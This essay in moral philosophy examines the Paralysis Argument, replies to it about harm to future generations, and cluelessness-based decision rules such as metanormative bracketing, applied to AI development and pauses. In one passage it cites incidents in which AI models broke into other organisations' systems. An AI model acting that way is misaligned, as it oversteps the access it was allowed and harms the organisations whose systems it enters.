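People who want AI companies to respect a constraint against harming others have to respect it too, and so does any government that imposes a pause. This would be awkward if the constraint forbade nearly everything anyone does. The replies to everyday paralysis explain why people may drive and cook even though this slightly endangers their neighbours, but they don't cover effects on later generations.

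In *The Paralysis Argument*, MacAskill and Mogensen (2019; journal version 2021) argue that ordinary acts cause many deaths in the distant future, so anyone who accepts the usual constraints on doing harm should try to do as little as possible. They mention that the ideal death in Jain ethics is to sit motionless until one starves, harming no living thing, but they don't recommend this. They think the conclusion is absurd, which gives us reason to doubt the principles behind it. They also believe that unforeseeable effects are an even bigger problem for opponents of consequentialism than for consequentialists, although cluelessness about total value is usually an objection to consequentialism.

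### How a trip to the shop causes deaths

Suppose a woman drives to the supermarket for milk and slows a few other drivers by a second or two. As with Greaves's old lady crossing the road, the delay can change which child somebody conceives that evening, because if the timing shifts, a different one of about 200 million sperm will probably fertilise the egg. MacAskill and Mogensen accept that many trips change no conceptions, but they think each trip has a significant chance of changing at least one. A child conceived as a result will grow up, delay other people and have children, so the number of altered conceptions grows with each generation.

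Some of these new people will kill somebody. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal. A hundred motorists who exist only because of the trip can therefore expect about one fatal crash between them. The trip also prevents deaths, because other dangerous drivers will never exist. Over many centuries, the deaths caused and the deaths prevented could each reach the thousands or even millions.

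MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a sealed box containing a pair of magic dice, the Dice of Fortuna. Nobody knows how many sides the dice have. Anyone who shakes the box gets $1. A roll below the average saves a life, and any other roll kills someone. They say that shaking the box would be wrong on standard nonconsequentialist views, because neither the dollar nor the chance of saving a life makes up for the chance of killing someone. They think driving to the supermarket is much the same.

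### Why doing nothing comes out best

This verdict rests on two principles. The first, the doctrine of doing and allowing, holds that reasons against doing harm are stronger than reasons against allowing equal harm. In an example from Philippa Foot, a man driving to save five people from the tide can reach them in time only by driving over someone on a narrow path. Most people think he must let the five drown.

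Shelly Kagan pointed out that this doctrine doesn't fully explain the verdict, since driving on would also actively save five people. The explanation also requires the harm-benefit asymmetry, which makes the reasons against killing stronger than the reasons to save.

Suppose that doing harm counts twice as much as doing equal good or allowing equal harm. One unforeseeable effect of the trip has an even chance of killing or saving someone. If the woman stays at home, people will still die or survive in ways nobody can predict, but she will merely allow these outcomes.

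| | Someone dies | Someone is saved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| She drives | −2 | +1 | −0.5 |
| She stays at home | −1 | +1 | 0 |

With a thousand such effects, driving scores −500 and staying at home still scores 0. A carton of milk is not worth 500 lives. Double weight is also modest, since the verdict about the jeep requires killing to count more than five times as much as saving. With the tenfold weight that ruled out jumping the bridge with a donor heart, each effect would score −4.5.

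Doing something much better than buying milk wouldn't help. If she pulled a drowning child out of a river, the rescue itself would add 1 to the score, but everything the child and its descendants went on to do would also be an effect of her act. She also couldn't safely hide in a bomb shelter in Utah, because buying it, travelling there and stocking it with food would all affect other people.

Staying at home scores better partly because allowing someone to be saved counts as much as saving them. Someone might reject this and say that doing good is better than allowing it by the same margin that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The bottom row would then have 0 instead of +1 for a person saved. Staying at home would also average −0.5, so there would be no reason to prefer it.

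MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a case in which you have the only vial of a drug. You can use it to save one person, or let somebody else use it to save five people whom you can't reach. If allowing a benefit counted for nothing, you should save the one, but clearly you should let the five be saved. The case doesn't rule out a smaller difference between doing and allowing good. But if allowing a rescue counted for half as much as performing one, staying at home would average −0.25, which is still better than driving. Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh (2025), in *Notes to Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, cite the same point against the suggestion that unforeseeable benefits cancel the harms.

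The calculation also requires a step from objective to subjective reasons. Objective reasons depend on what will actually happen, such as whether the trip will kill someone. The woman can't know that, so she has to act on subjective reasons, which depend on her evidence. MacAskill and Mogensen derive the subjective reasons from the objective ones by Lazar's method of weighting reasons by probability, with a death she causes counted as worse than one she allows.

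Someone who follows Tenenbaum could reject this step and say that driving to the shop is not an act of endangering people in the distant future. That would avoid paralysis, but his distinction is still hard to apply to unfamiliar activities.

### Attempts to disown the distant harms

Lenman would answer that unforeseeable effects ordinarily have no bearing on whether an act is right. MacAskill and Mogensen ask what "foresee" means here. If it meant knowing for certain that harm would follow, people could be as reckless as they liked. It might instead mean knowing that the harm was more probable than some fixed threshold. But suppose you are about to press a button for a small reward, knowing that the chance of killing one person is just below the threshold. If you then learned that the button would kill a million people with the same probability, you would obviously need to reconsider. Taking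 both probability and severity into account avoids this problem, but the Paralysis Argument already takes both into account.

Another, simpler problem with Lenman's answer is that people can foresee harm without knowing who will suffer it. Unruh (2020), in *Doing and Allowing Harm to Future Generations*, imagines someone who can pour an unknown chemical into a well, knowing only that it will eventually turn into poison. He can't say who will drink it or when, but he can foresee that the well will become dangerous, and this is a reason not to pour it in. Similarly, a shopper who has learned how conceptions work can foresee that some people will die because of her trip, even though she can't say who.

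Perhaps the later drivers are responsible for those deaths, not the woman who bought milk. MacAskill and Mogensen answer with an arms trader who could sell weapons to a dictator, knowing that they will kill civilians and that a competitor will make the sale if he doesn't. He should refuse, even though other people would do the killing. This shows that other people's choices don't always relieve you of responsibility, but it doesn't show that they never do, and the trader, unlike the woman, knows what the weapons are for. In any case, the woman can't defend herself by pointing to other people's choices, because many of the distant deaths are accidents that nobody chose.

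Another suggestion is that the causal chain is too long and tangled for the original behaviour to count as doing harm. On Fiona Woollard's theory, someone does harm only if an unbroken sequence of suitable facts connects their behaviour to the harm. Suitable facts are usually about what is present rather than what is absent. Over several centuries, at least one link in the chain will almost certainly be unsuitable.

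MacAskill and Mogensen reply with a conjuror who invites you to press a button on an enormous box. Inside is a machine with millions of hidden parts, and he knows only that pressing the button will leave a particular member of the audience dead. If you press it, you kill that person, even though nobody can check the causal steps in between. The example works well against the suggestion that complexity turns doing harm into allowing it. But it differs importantly from the trip to the shop, because you know beforehand who will die.

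Another reply is that the trip can't harm people who owe their existence to it. On one popular account, an act harms you only if you would have been better off without it. People who would never have existed without the trip would not have been better off without it, so once they have replaced everyone else, the trip can no longer harm anyone. MacAskill and Mogensen answer that many nonconsequentialists reject this account, on which it is also hard to explain what is wrong with selling arms to the dictator if his victims would die anyway. Besides, the new drivers will crash into people who would have existed in any case. MacAskill and Mogensen think it would take hundreds or thousands of years for such people to disappear. That may be an overestimate, since changes in who exists spread quickly, but even a few decades of crashes would give the trip a negative score.

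### Whether sitting still avoids doing harm

The argument also relies on the premise that someone who sits still merely allows whatever follows, which isn't always true. Jonathan Bennett imagined an earthquake that throws you on top of another person, who will suffocate unless you move. If you stay where you are, you seem to kill her rather than merely let her die.

Bennett held, roughly, that you make something happen if it wouldn't have happened had you moved in most of the other ways open to you. Since the slightest movement changes who will exist, the exact future that follows from sitting still would not have followed from most of the alternatives. On his theory, then, you make that future happen by sitting still, just as you would make a different one happen by driving, so sitting still has no advantage.

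MacAskill and Mogensen point out that you can make a combination of events happen while merely allowing each event in it. Suppose you sit still and three people die. If you had done anything else, two of them would have died, with each pair equally common among your other options. Each person would have died under two-thirds of the alternatives, so by Bennett's test you merely allow each death. But all three die only if you sit still, so you make the combination happen. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that this is hard to grasp.

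They also doubt Bennett's theory because of its verdict on the following case. If Henry stays still in a sealed room, dust will settle on an electric circuit and set off an explosion that kills Bill. Most people would say that Henry lets Bill die. In Warren Quinn's version, Henry is also holding a net that will catch five falling people if he keeps it exactly where it is. It seems permissible for him to stay still and save the five. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* contrasts this with another of Quinn's cases, in which any movement by Henry would set off the explosion. There it would be wrong for him to move, even to save five people.

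This is still the least secure part of the argument, as MacAskill and Mogensen partly concede. They can't say exactly why staying still after the earthquake counts as killing, and they aren't fully confident that their argument supports immobility. If it doesn't, they suspect it supports something almost as unpleasant, such as giving in to every impulse and never making plans.

Unruh doesn't challenge them on this point. She thinks that if everything a person could do counted as doing harm, the person should presumably do as little harm as possible, which could mean devoting their life to later generations.

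### Acts that raise nobody's risk

A more promising reply appeals to each possible victim's prospects beforehand. As far as anyone can tell, today's trip to the shop is as likely to save someone alive 200 years from now from a fatal crash as to cause her one. The same is true of everyone else who might be affected in this way, and the shopper benefits by getting her milk. So on an ex ante view, nobody seems to have grounds for complaint.

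MacAskill and Mogensen object with a case from Frances Kamm. A town is thinking of buying an ambulance with software that disables the brakes whenever running someone over would save more patients on board. Every resident would be more likely to survive if the town bought it. Yet buying it seems wrong, for the same reason that the man in the jeep may not drive over the person on the path. If so, a constraint can apply to an act that improves everyone's prospects.

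Unruh accepts this verdict but defends a narrower version of the reply. She imagines that Ann puts a rock on the rail of a motorway bridge, where it will very probably fall on the traffic. In a second case, a rock is already on the rail, and Ann, who can't just take it away, swaps it for an identical one. The new rock will probably fall at a different time and hit a different car, so Ann may well kill somebody who would otherwise have lived, but she hasn't increased any driver's risk. Unruh thinks this makes the swap much easier to justify, and that the trip to the shop resembles it.

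Unruh says the ambulance differs from the trip to the shop because the constraint applies to particular harms, not to a person's overall prospects. The ambulance makes each resident more likely to be run over and killed, though it compensates for this with better medical care. Similarly, a company can't excuse a product that causes one kind of cancer by pointing out that it prevents another. The trip to the shop doesn't make anyone in the distant future more likely to suffer any particular harm.

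Some people may feel that knowing somebody will die is bad enough. Unruh replies with the example of an officer running a mass vaccination. She has two stores of vaccine, each with the same proportion of contaminated vials that will cause the disease. She uses the second store because it involves less paperwork. Her choice almost certainly changes who falls ill, but not anyone's chance of falling ill, and it seems permissible. Unruh adds that the people who fall ill may have a claim to compensation, which is a separate matter from whether the officer should have acted differently.

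Her later article *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023) explores the view that if an act doesn't raise anyone's risk beforehand, the reason against doing harm is no stronger than the reason against allowing it. On this view, the −2 in the table becomes −1. Driving and staying at home then both score 0, so wanting milk is enough reason for the woman to drive.

This is the best reply to the Paralysis Argument, but it depends on the risks really being equal. That is plausible for a trip to the shop, which resembles Greaves's easy cases. In her harder cases, perhaps nobody is justified in saying that later people's risk is unchanged.

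The other weakness concerns harm that would have happened anyway. In an example by Frances Howard-Snyder, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, a Nazi officer named Franz tortures a prisoner to death. If Franz had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing at the same time. Franz hasn't raised the prisoner's risk, but the fact that Hans would have done the same hardly makes Franz's act less wrong.

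Unruh responds that in such cases nobody can ever be sure the victim would have died anyway, and that this doubt partly explains our reaction. But even if Hans were perfectly reliable, Franz would still seem to have a stronger reason to refrain than a bystander has to intervene. A defender of the reply could limit it to people whose evidence gives them no idea whether they will harm or protect anyone. It would then cover the woman buying milk but not Franz, who knows exactly whom he is torturing. The limited reply wouldn't settle the cases of the rock and the vaccine, but it is enough to avoid paralysis.

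### Harm that nobody intends

In a blog post, *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), Chappell discusses another way to avoid this conclusion, which he credits to David O'Brien. According to the doctrine of double effect, harm that one intends, or uses as a means, is harder to justify than harm that one merely foresees. The woman doesn't intend anyone's death and doesn't need anyone to die in order to get her milk. If the special constraints cover only intended harm, her trip doesn't violate them.

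Chappell acknowledges that a constraint only on intended harm wouldn't rule out what the man in the jeep does, though most people who believe in constraints want one that does. The man doesn't intend to kill the person on the path either, since he would reach the beach just as quickly if the path were empty. Chappell adds that Howard Nye made a very similar paralysis argument in 2014 and argued against this escape, partly by comparing small intended harms with much larger side effects.

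Chappell suspects that our belief in constraints mostly reflects how salient a victim is. We are horrified by harm to someone we can see or touch, but we feel little about statistical deaths centuries from now. If salience is the whole explanation, the constraints have no principled basis even in familiar cases.

But salience doesn't seem to explain our judgements very well. We would condemn someone who posts a poisoned cake to a random address on another continent, even though he will never see the victim. The woman may wave to a neighbour on her way to the shop, knowing that her trip could lengthen or shorten his life by a route nobody can trace. He is salient to her, but that doesn't give her a reason to turn back. Whether she has any evidence that she is putting somebody in danger matters more.

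### The escape through the far future

MacAskill and Mogensen prefer another response. The calculation against driving weighs a small foreseeable benefit against enormous unforeseeable harms. Someone who works to prevent an engineered pandemic is also trying to do enormous good, so the harms don't automatically rule out that work.

Southan, who wrote a summary of the argument, says this escape depends on two further claims. The first is that a large enough benefit can justify doing harm, even though harm counts for more than benefit. The second is that only tireless work for the long-run future reliably produces benefits that large. If 10¹⁶ people may live in the future, as Bostrom estimates, a score of −500 is trivial compared with even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction.

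MacAskill and Mogensen write that to escape paralysis, "your every motion must be at the service of posterity". They are willing to accept such a demanding life. They point out that consequentialism is similarly demanding, so people who believe in constraints could no longer object to it on those grounds. Unruh thinks her reply makes such devotion unnecessary. She suggests that we have more limited duties, such as setting up political and economic systems that reduce future harm.

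Critics of AI developers who use this escape would need the long-run forecasts that their case was supposed to avoid. If only acts that greatly improve the far future are permissible, they would have to show that campaigning for a pause is such an act, and people who want faster AI could try to show the same about speeding it up. DiGiovanni's made-up figures for AI control research show how easily such an estimate can change from positive to negative.

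The harm-benefit asymmetry makes this forecasting test even harder to pass. Suppose a project makes a long human future more likely, and that future has a 60% chance of being good, with a value of 100, and a 40% chance of being bad, with a value of −100. The expected value is +20 if good and bad count equally, but −20 if harms that the project helps to cause count double. Someone who accepts the Paralysis Argument might therefore find that even protecting humanity's future is forbidden, unless she is very confident that the future will be good.

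### Whether saving the shopper also excuses the developer

Critics of AI developers would do better to accept Unruh's reply, at least in its limited form, because it lets them separate foreseeable danger to living people from unforeseeable effects on later ones. A company building a system that might kill everyone can foresee an increase in a particular risk to each of the eight billion people now alive. The evidence for this danger includes the incidents in which models broke into other organisations' systems. The woman buying milk has no comparable evidence that her trip will lead to a particular person's death 200 years from now.

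Duties not to impose risk can protect future people as well as present ones. Someone who pours a toxic chemical into a well endangers everyone who will drink from it, including people not yet born. An AI developer could likewise wrong future people if there were good evidence that its system would harm them. But critics of AI development don't need that evidence to argue for restraint if the danger to people alive now is serious enough.

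A developer might reply that AI could also cure these people's diseases, so they are as likely to benefit as to suffer. The ambulance case raises the same issue. MacAskill and Mogensen disagree with Unruh about paralysis, but all three think the town may not buy an ambulance that runs people over, even though every resident would be more likely to survive with it. If they are right, a developer can't justify a launch merely by showing, perhaps with Bostrom's model, that it would increase everyone's life expectancy. Someone who thinks the town should buy the ambulance has less reason to object to such a launch.

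Some of the other replies would excuse the developer as well as the shopper. No AI company intends to kill everyone, so a constraint that covered only intended harm would leave only a comparison of expected harms and benefits. A rule that excused people whenever another agent intervened would help a company whose AI system or customers did the killing. If a long and obscure causal chain were an excuse, the developers of large AI models would benefit most, because those models are about as close as real machines get to the conjuror's box. Critics should reject these replies, even though they would make it easier to defend a trip to the shop.

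Unruh's own version leaves developers one possible defence. A company that knows a rival will build an equally deadly system if it doesn't might say that it isn't raising anyone's risk, so its reason to stop is no stronger than its reason to prevent other people from doing harm. Franz could say the same about Hans. The limited version of the reply rules out this defence, because the company, unlike the shopper, knows what kind of danger it is creating. The more serious defence, that people are safer because the company keeps competing, would still have to be considered.

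### Whether halting AI counts as doing nothing

Although the Paralysis Argument favours inaction, it provides no particular objection to AI development, because it rules out buying milk for the same reason that it rules out training a model.

A halt also counts as action in the relevant sense. A company that stops training models has to cancel contracts and find other work for its staff, who will then commute at different times and meet different people. Campaigners drive to rallies, and inspectors fly to data centres. All of this changes who will exist later, so each of these activities would get a large negative score. The argument therefore implies that campaigners and inspectors, like AI engineers, should do almost nothing.

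The constraint against imposing risk doesn't require anyone to be inactive. A developer can satisfy it by not building dangerous systems while continuing its other work. A government that enforces a pause still has to justify the foreseeable effects on developers and patients, but if Unruh is right, it doesn't have to justify every unpredictable change in who will be born.

Doing nothing is sometimes the wrong way to respect the constraint. If a company discovers that a model already running on its servers is dangerous and does nothing, the model keeps running. In *Letting Climate Change*, Unruh examines people who fail to stop a harm that they set in motion. She classifies this as an unusual kind of allowing harm, and adds that it matters morally that the harm comes from one's own agency. On that view, the company has a stronger reason than a bystander to switch the model off, and should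 do so promptly.

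## Whether constraints still guide action when long-run consequences are unknown

Unruh's reply means critics of AI developers don't have to count every accident their campaign might cause over the coming centuries. But most people who believe in constraints also think consequences matter, so if nobody can assess an act's largest consequences, they may be unable to say whether a constraint against it still holds.

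In 2026, an essay competition on the Effective Altruism Forum offered prizes for responses to DiGiovanni's argument that nobody has an impartial reason to prefer one act to another. DiGiovanni holds that rules such as avoiding dishonesty can still guide people. One critic replied that the arguments from cluelessness against consequentialism also seem to undermine other ways of making decisions.

*A case for ignoring unawareness* (2026), one of the competition entries, starts from the response to DiGiovanni that if we have no good reason for any choice, we may as well assume his argument is wrong and carry on as before. DiGiovanni answers that people have other reasons for acting and should follow those instead, but this answer fails if cluelessness undermines those reasons too.

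The critic gave no argument that unknown long-run consequences stop constraints from guiding action, but others have raised this worry. Tremlett and Aldred (2026), in *Announcing: Cluelessness Critiques Competition*, quote a judge who thinks any plausible moral view needs some limited form of consequentialism, which would tell you, for example, to save two drowning children instead of one, other things being equal. The judge wanted to know how this part of morality could work "without bringing cluelessness back in". Williamson (2022), in the philosophy thesis *On Cluelessness*, develops a cluelessness argument against views that compare people's claims and ignore those too weak to be relevant. On such a view, no number of headaches could outweigh a death.

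### How the far future can affect a constraint

Most views that include constraints also include a duty to do good. On some of them, a person first rules out every act that violates a constraint, then picks whichever remaining act does the most good. Suppose a developer could train a dangerous model, sell only narrow medical systems, or close down. If nobody knows whether selling medical systems or closing down would be better over the next million years, the developer has no basis on this view for choosing between them, but the constraint still rules out training the dangerous model.

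Cluelessness is a bigger problem if constraints are weighed against benefits, as they are when Lazar weights reasons by their probability. With the tenfold weight on killing, a 1% chance of killing eight billion people counts as 800 million deaths. Suppose that developing AI also changes the chance that Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people will exist by one in a thousand, but nobody knows in which direction. The expected gain or loss is 10¹³ lives, 12,500 times the 800 million deaths counted against development. We then can't tell from this view whether the developer should go ahead.

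A constraint can also have an override threshold, an amount of good above which it gives way. Many people who think it wrong to kill an innocent person would allow it if it were the only way to save a city. Suppose the constraint against imposing a 1% risk of extinction gives way when the act would do more good than saving a billion lives. If the far future counts, reasonable estimates of the net good AI would do might range from −10¹³ to +10¹³ lives. Nobody could then tell whether AI would do enough good to override the constraint.

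Someone who thinks a constraint gives way when the good at stake passes some threshold needs a rule for cases where reasonable sets of probabilities disagree about whether it does. One possible rule is to keep the constraint unless every reasonable set puts the good above the threshold. The opposite rule is to drop it unless every reasonable set puts the good below the threshold. The second rule would be disastrous, because a murderer could always say that nobody can rule out enormous benefits to the far future. Anyone who believes in constraints therefore has a strong reason to place the burden of proof on the person who wants an exception.

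This protects the constraint only against people who admit that they are clueless. Someone who follows Elga and always uses precise probabilities might guess that faster AI development raises the chance of 10¹⁶ future lives by one in a million. That is an expected gain of ten billion lives, ten times the threshold, so it overrides the constraint. Someone else might guess that faster development lowers the chance by the same amount, in which case the constraint holds. If the override counts all consequences, then for both people the case against AI developers depends on a long-run forecast.

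### Absolute constraints and limited overrides

An absolute constraint avoids this problem, since no amount of good can override it. But it would forbid the mission to deflect the asteroid because the mission has a small chance of making the impact certain, and few people could accept that result.

A more plausible view lets only foreseeable effects override the constraint. It would allow the asteroid mission, because astronomers can predict an impact. It would also allow a developer to take a large risk if the system were the only way to stop a plague that was about to kill everyone. Ordinary disease could count as well. About 62 million people die each year, so if superintelligence could prevent all of those deaths, a 20-year delay would lead to about 1.2 billion deaths, which exceeds the threshold of a billion, while a one-year delay would fall far below it. Critics of developers would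 still have to estimate what AI could do for people alive now, but they could leave out effects over the next million years.

It is harder to say which effects are foreseeable. Almost everyone can foresee that superintelligence would change the far future enormously, so the override has to be limited to effects whose direction we can predict from the evidence.

The reason for this limit is that an override is an excuse for endangering someone, and it has to be one that person could be expected to accept. A woman might accept the risk if a developer told her that only its system could save her or millions of others from a plague, but the developer could hardly expect her to accept it on the grounds that the system might make the distant future much better or much worse.

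Another competition entrant limits the override differently, by separating people's claims from the value of creating more people. On this view, everyone who will exist has a claim not to suffer serious harm, but nobody has a claim to be created, and no number of extra happy lives can weigh against a claim. The prospect of trillions of happy people would therefore not justify endangering people alive today.

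That removes much of the good that supporters of faster AI expect from the far future, but not the possible suffering, because the victims of a terrible future would have claims. A developer could still say that its system would prevent such a future, and nobody could reliably check this. The entrant accepts that much of the cluelessness remains. The view also implies that a peaceful, voluntary extinction would wrong nobody.

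### How one unclear verdict spreads

Many people aren't sure whether consequentialism or a view with constraints is correct. William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed that such people score each option on every moral view they take seriously, multiply each score by their confidence in the view, and choose the option with the highest total.

Suppose someone gives a weight of 0.9 to a consequentialist view that counts the whole future. Compared with unrestrained AI development, it scores restraint somewhere between −1,000 and +1,000, and nothing in the evidence narrows the range. She gives the remaining 0.1 to a constraint view that scores restraint at +10. The total then runs from

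0.9 × (−1,000) + 0.1 × 10 = −899 to 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 10 = +901.

Her overall verdict is unclear, although the only view that recommends anything recommends restraint. These scores would give her a clear verdict only if she were more than 99% confident in the constraint view. The same problem arises with much easier choices. *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (DiGiovanni, 2025) gives the example of kicking a puppy, which could conceivably prevent human extinction if an outraged onlooker then worked harder at a job in AI safety. Someone with enough confidence in the consequentialist view could not condemn the kick.

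MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord offer a partial solution in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). They rescale the views so that none dominates merely because its numbers are bigger. In a choice between two options, restraint might then score either −1 or +1 on the consequentialist view, and +1 on the constraint view. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is either −0.8 or +1, so it is still unclear whether restraint is better. Restraint is clearly better only if the constraint view has more than half the weight. DiGiovanni finds the arguments for cluelessness too strong to assume that it will have that much.

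Lee Elkin suggested in 2024 settling the choice by a vote instead, in which each option's score is the total credence in the views that permit it. The consequentialist view can't rule out either option, so its credence counts towards both, while the constraint view permits only restraint. With credences of 0.9 in the consequentialist view and 0.1 in the constraint view, restraint wins by 1 to 0.9.

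Voting fails to account for how much is at stake. DiGiovanni considers someone who is 51% confident that shrimp hardly matter morally and 49% confident that they matter a great deal. If she would enjoy eating them, she should eat them under voting, even though she would gain only a little pleasure if the first view is right and do serious harm if the second is.

### Setting aside the views that cannot compare

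DiGiovanni's own solution, metanormative bracketing, keeps the scores but leaves out the views that make the total unclear. It works as follows for a choice between two options.

1. List the moral views you take seriously and give each one a weight. Each view includes rules for forming beliefs and choosing under uncertainty, as well as a moral theory.
2. Decide how to combine their scores, for example by adding them up according to their weights.
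3. Find every set of views whose combined score clearly favours one option. A set can contain a single view.
4. Keep only the sets that you can't enlarge without losing a clear verdict.
5. If all the sets you have kept favour the same option, choose it.

In the example, the constraint view alone gives restraint a weighted score of +1. Adding the consequentialist view makes the total unclear, and that view gives no clear verdict on its own. The constraint view by itself is therefore the only set of views with a clear verdict, so restraint is preferred overall.

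One objection is that this ignores a view that the person gives nine-tenths of her weight, and that an enormous amount could be at stake if that view is true. DiGiovanni answers that a view that can't rank the options gives no reason against either choice. This seems right, although a strict consequentialist still can't treat the far future as a tie. Someone who is unsure about consequentialism isn't bound to reason as if it were true.

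The result can change if a third view also favours one option. Suppose the person moves 0.1 of her weight from the consequentialist view to one that counts only near-term effects and favours faster AI because of the diseases it might cure. This leaves 0.8 on the consequentialist view and 0.1 on each of the others. Including the consequentialist view would still make any total unclear, so she leaves it out, but she can combine the other two.

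| Near-term view's score for restraint | Combined score with the constraint view | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | +0.5 | Restraint |
| −30 | −2 | Faster AI |
| Anywhere from −30 to −5 | −2 to +0.5 | Either is permissible |

In the last row, the constraint view and the near-term view each give a clear verdict, but the verdicts conflict. Neither view can incorporate the other, so DiGiovanni's rule allows both options.

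The near-term view can also favour delaying AI. If only deaths count, a year's delay is worthwhile when it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points, and the near-term and constraint views would then agree. Whether they agree therefore depends largely on estimates of near-term risk and of how quickly safety research can reduce it.

The answer also depends on how wrong it is to impose risk under the constraint view, compared with how bad the lost lives are under the near-term view. There is no agreed way to weigh one against the other. DiGiovanni doesn't assume that we can put all views on a common scale, and his rule gives less guidance when we can't.

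Real choices about AI usually involve more than two options, and comparing them in pairs can produce a cycle. Suppose halting development beats slowing it by 1 point, slowing beats racing by 50, and racing beats halting by 2. This can happen because the person may leave out different views in each comparison. If she rejected every option that lost to another, she would reject all three.

DiGiovanni first rejects an option only if another option beats both it and everything it beats. That leaves all three options here. He then scores each option by adding its margins of victory and subtracting its margins of defeat. Halting gets 1 − 2 = −1, slowing gets 50 − 1 = 49, and racing gets 2 − 50 = −48, so she should slow down. He presents this scoring as one possible method and says others may be better.

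### Leaving out people instead of moral views

*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reason for consequentialists to act on near-term effects without giving any weight to constraints. It leaves out the people for whom the effects of a choice are unclear, rather than moral views.

Their main example is Mogensen's choice between malaria nets and wishes for sick children. The nets are worth 10 to a child who would otherwise get malaria, and a wish is worth 1 to the child who receives it. The outcome for future generations is worth −100 if resources run out and +50 if they don't. If the donor pays for the wish, the chance that resources run out is 30%. If she pays for nets, it is somewhere between 30% and 80%, because the population might grow.

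Paying for the wish has an expected value of 1 + 0.3 × (−100) + 0.7 × 50 = 6. Paying for nets has an expected value anywhere from −60 to +15, so it is unclear which option is better overall. But the nets are clearly better for the two children taken together, by 10 to 1. Because including future generations makes the comparison unclear, Kollin and colleagues leave them out and recommend the nets.

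Bracketing can be done in two ways. Bottom-up bracketing leaves out each person for whom it is unclear which option is better. Top-down bracketing selects the largest groups for which it is clear which option is better. The two methods can give different results, as in the following case, where nobody has any idea how likely either outcome is.

| | Ann | Ben | Carl | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
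| Option A, first outcome | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| Option A, second outcome | 1 | 0 | 10 | 11 |
| Option B, first outcome | 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Option B, second outcome | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |

Option B produces more good whatever happens, but it is unclear which option is better for Ben or for Carl. Bottom-up bracketing therefore leaves out both men and selects option A, because it is better for Ann. Top-down bracketing selects option B, because it is clearly better for the three people together. Kollin and colleagues prefer the top-down method for this reason.

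One of the competition's winning essays defends the bottom-up method on the grounds that altruistic reasons come from individual people, and only Ann has a clear complaint. This is close to the contractualist idea of justifying an act to each person. But a contractualist could add that Ben and Carl both have reason to want option B if they think the outcomes equally likely. One judge moved somewhat towards the essay's view but doubted that either method would give much practical guidance, because a malaria donation also seems good for some people in the distant future and bad for others.

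DiGiovanni, who helped write *Bracketing Cluelessness*, has a similar worry about choosing what to leave out. Choices about AI will change who is born. If the units are people, someone can therefore build one group around the people who would exist only after a pause and another around those who would exist only without it, and the two groups favour different options. Using regions of space and time as the units may avoid the conflict, but it is hard to see why such a region should matter morally.

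Even if it works to leave out the people whom an act affects in unknown ways, doing so doesn't produce a constraint. In the donor heart case, the taxi driver can compare the effects on his passengers and the patient, so under this method he should jump the bridge. Critics of AI developers who rely on this method would have to argue that restraint is better for people in the near term. With metanormative bracketing, they can also give weight to the passengers' objection.

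### DiGiovanni's conclusion and the problem he leaves open

DiGiovanni thinks metanormative bracketing plausibly favours acting on near-term effects, but he isn't confident. His own reasoning combines it with the bracketing of consequences, which he gives only limited weight because of the difficulty about units.

The main threat to his conclusion comes from views that include a best guess about the far future. Suppose the person moves another 0.05 of her weight from the clueless view to one that scores restraint at −1,000. This view contributes −50, which outweighs the +1 from the constraint view. If its score were +1,000, it would decide the choice in favor of restraint. Even a little confidence in long-run forecasts could therefore determine the choice, although his argument was meant to work without them.

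DiGiovanni replies that the scores aren't on the same scale, because the reasons behind them differ in kind. He compares a 50% probability that a fair coin lands heads with a 50% probability that AI disempowers humanity, and the reasons for the first estimate are much stronger. He thinks the reasons for preferring any particular guess about the whole future are too weak to justify giving it overwhelming influence. This will not persuade people who reject his case against best guesses, and they may reasonably think he is relying on it again.

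He also allows that the answer may vary with the choice. A career devoted to the far future might mean giving up a great deal of near-term good, so he thinks his rule at least permits a career focused on the near term. But if a friend on an AI company's safety team urgently needed strategic advice, thinking about it would often sacrifice little near-term good. He believes the rule would then require giving the advice that the adviser's longtermist views recommend.

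DiGiovanni admits a gap concerning how to count moral views. In an example he credits to Kuutti Lappalainen, an engineer called Elena discovers a dangerous flaw in a product. She can leak it to the press, which would have the best consequences, or report it internally, which would be more loyal. Both options are permissible if she treats her moral beliefs as two broad views, but only one is permissible if she divides the same beliefs into four narrower views. DiGiovanni leaves it to future work to assess how serious this problem is.

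This problem is serious for constraints on imposing risk, because most people who accept them also care about outcomes. If the person with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 describes herself as torn between consequentialism and a constraint view, she can leave out consequentialism and choose restraint. If she says instead that she holds a single moral view on which both outcomes and constraints matter, restraint scores anywhere from −899 to +901 on that view, so she can't rank the options and has no other view to fall back on. Only her description of her beliefs differs between the two cases.

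DiGiovanni says in a footnote that theories which aren't purely consequentialist can still leave us clueless if they give consequences enough weight. For his purposes, he finds it helpful to treat these theories as combinations of several views. That division would let the constraint guide action on its own, but someone who thinks that outcomes and constraints together determine what is right may not think it describes her view.

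A competition entrant proposes a stricter rule to close the gap. People may group views only if the views share real content, such as a moral theory or a way of forming beliefs, and they must choose the grouping before looking at the case. A verdict counts only if it holds under every legitimate grouping. Kicking the puppy is still wrong under this rule, because it is wrong on nearly every view that has a clear verdict.

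Restraint would be harder to justify under this test. The test would favour restraint for the person in the example only if treating her beliefs as a single view were illegitimate. The entrant concedes that the rule would leave more choices undecided and that it doesn't identify a single correct way to divide up beliefs. It is still fairer than letting people describe their beliefs in whichever way gives the answer they want.

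DiGiovanni's rule also raises the question of why we may set aside moral views but not factual hypotheses. In the comments on his post, someone imagined a person who suspects that the effects of her acts fade within about a century. She knows what to do if they fade, but is clueless if they last. The rule doesn't let her ignore the possibility that they last, because that is a question of fact. DiGiovanni agreed that it was fair to be somewhat suspicious of giving moral views this special status, but he still thinks they are the natural units when someone is choosing between moral views.

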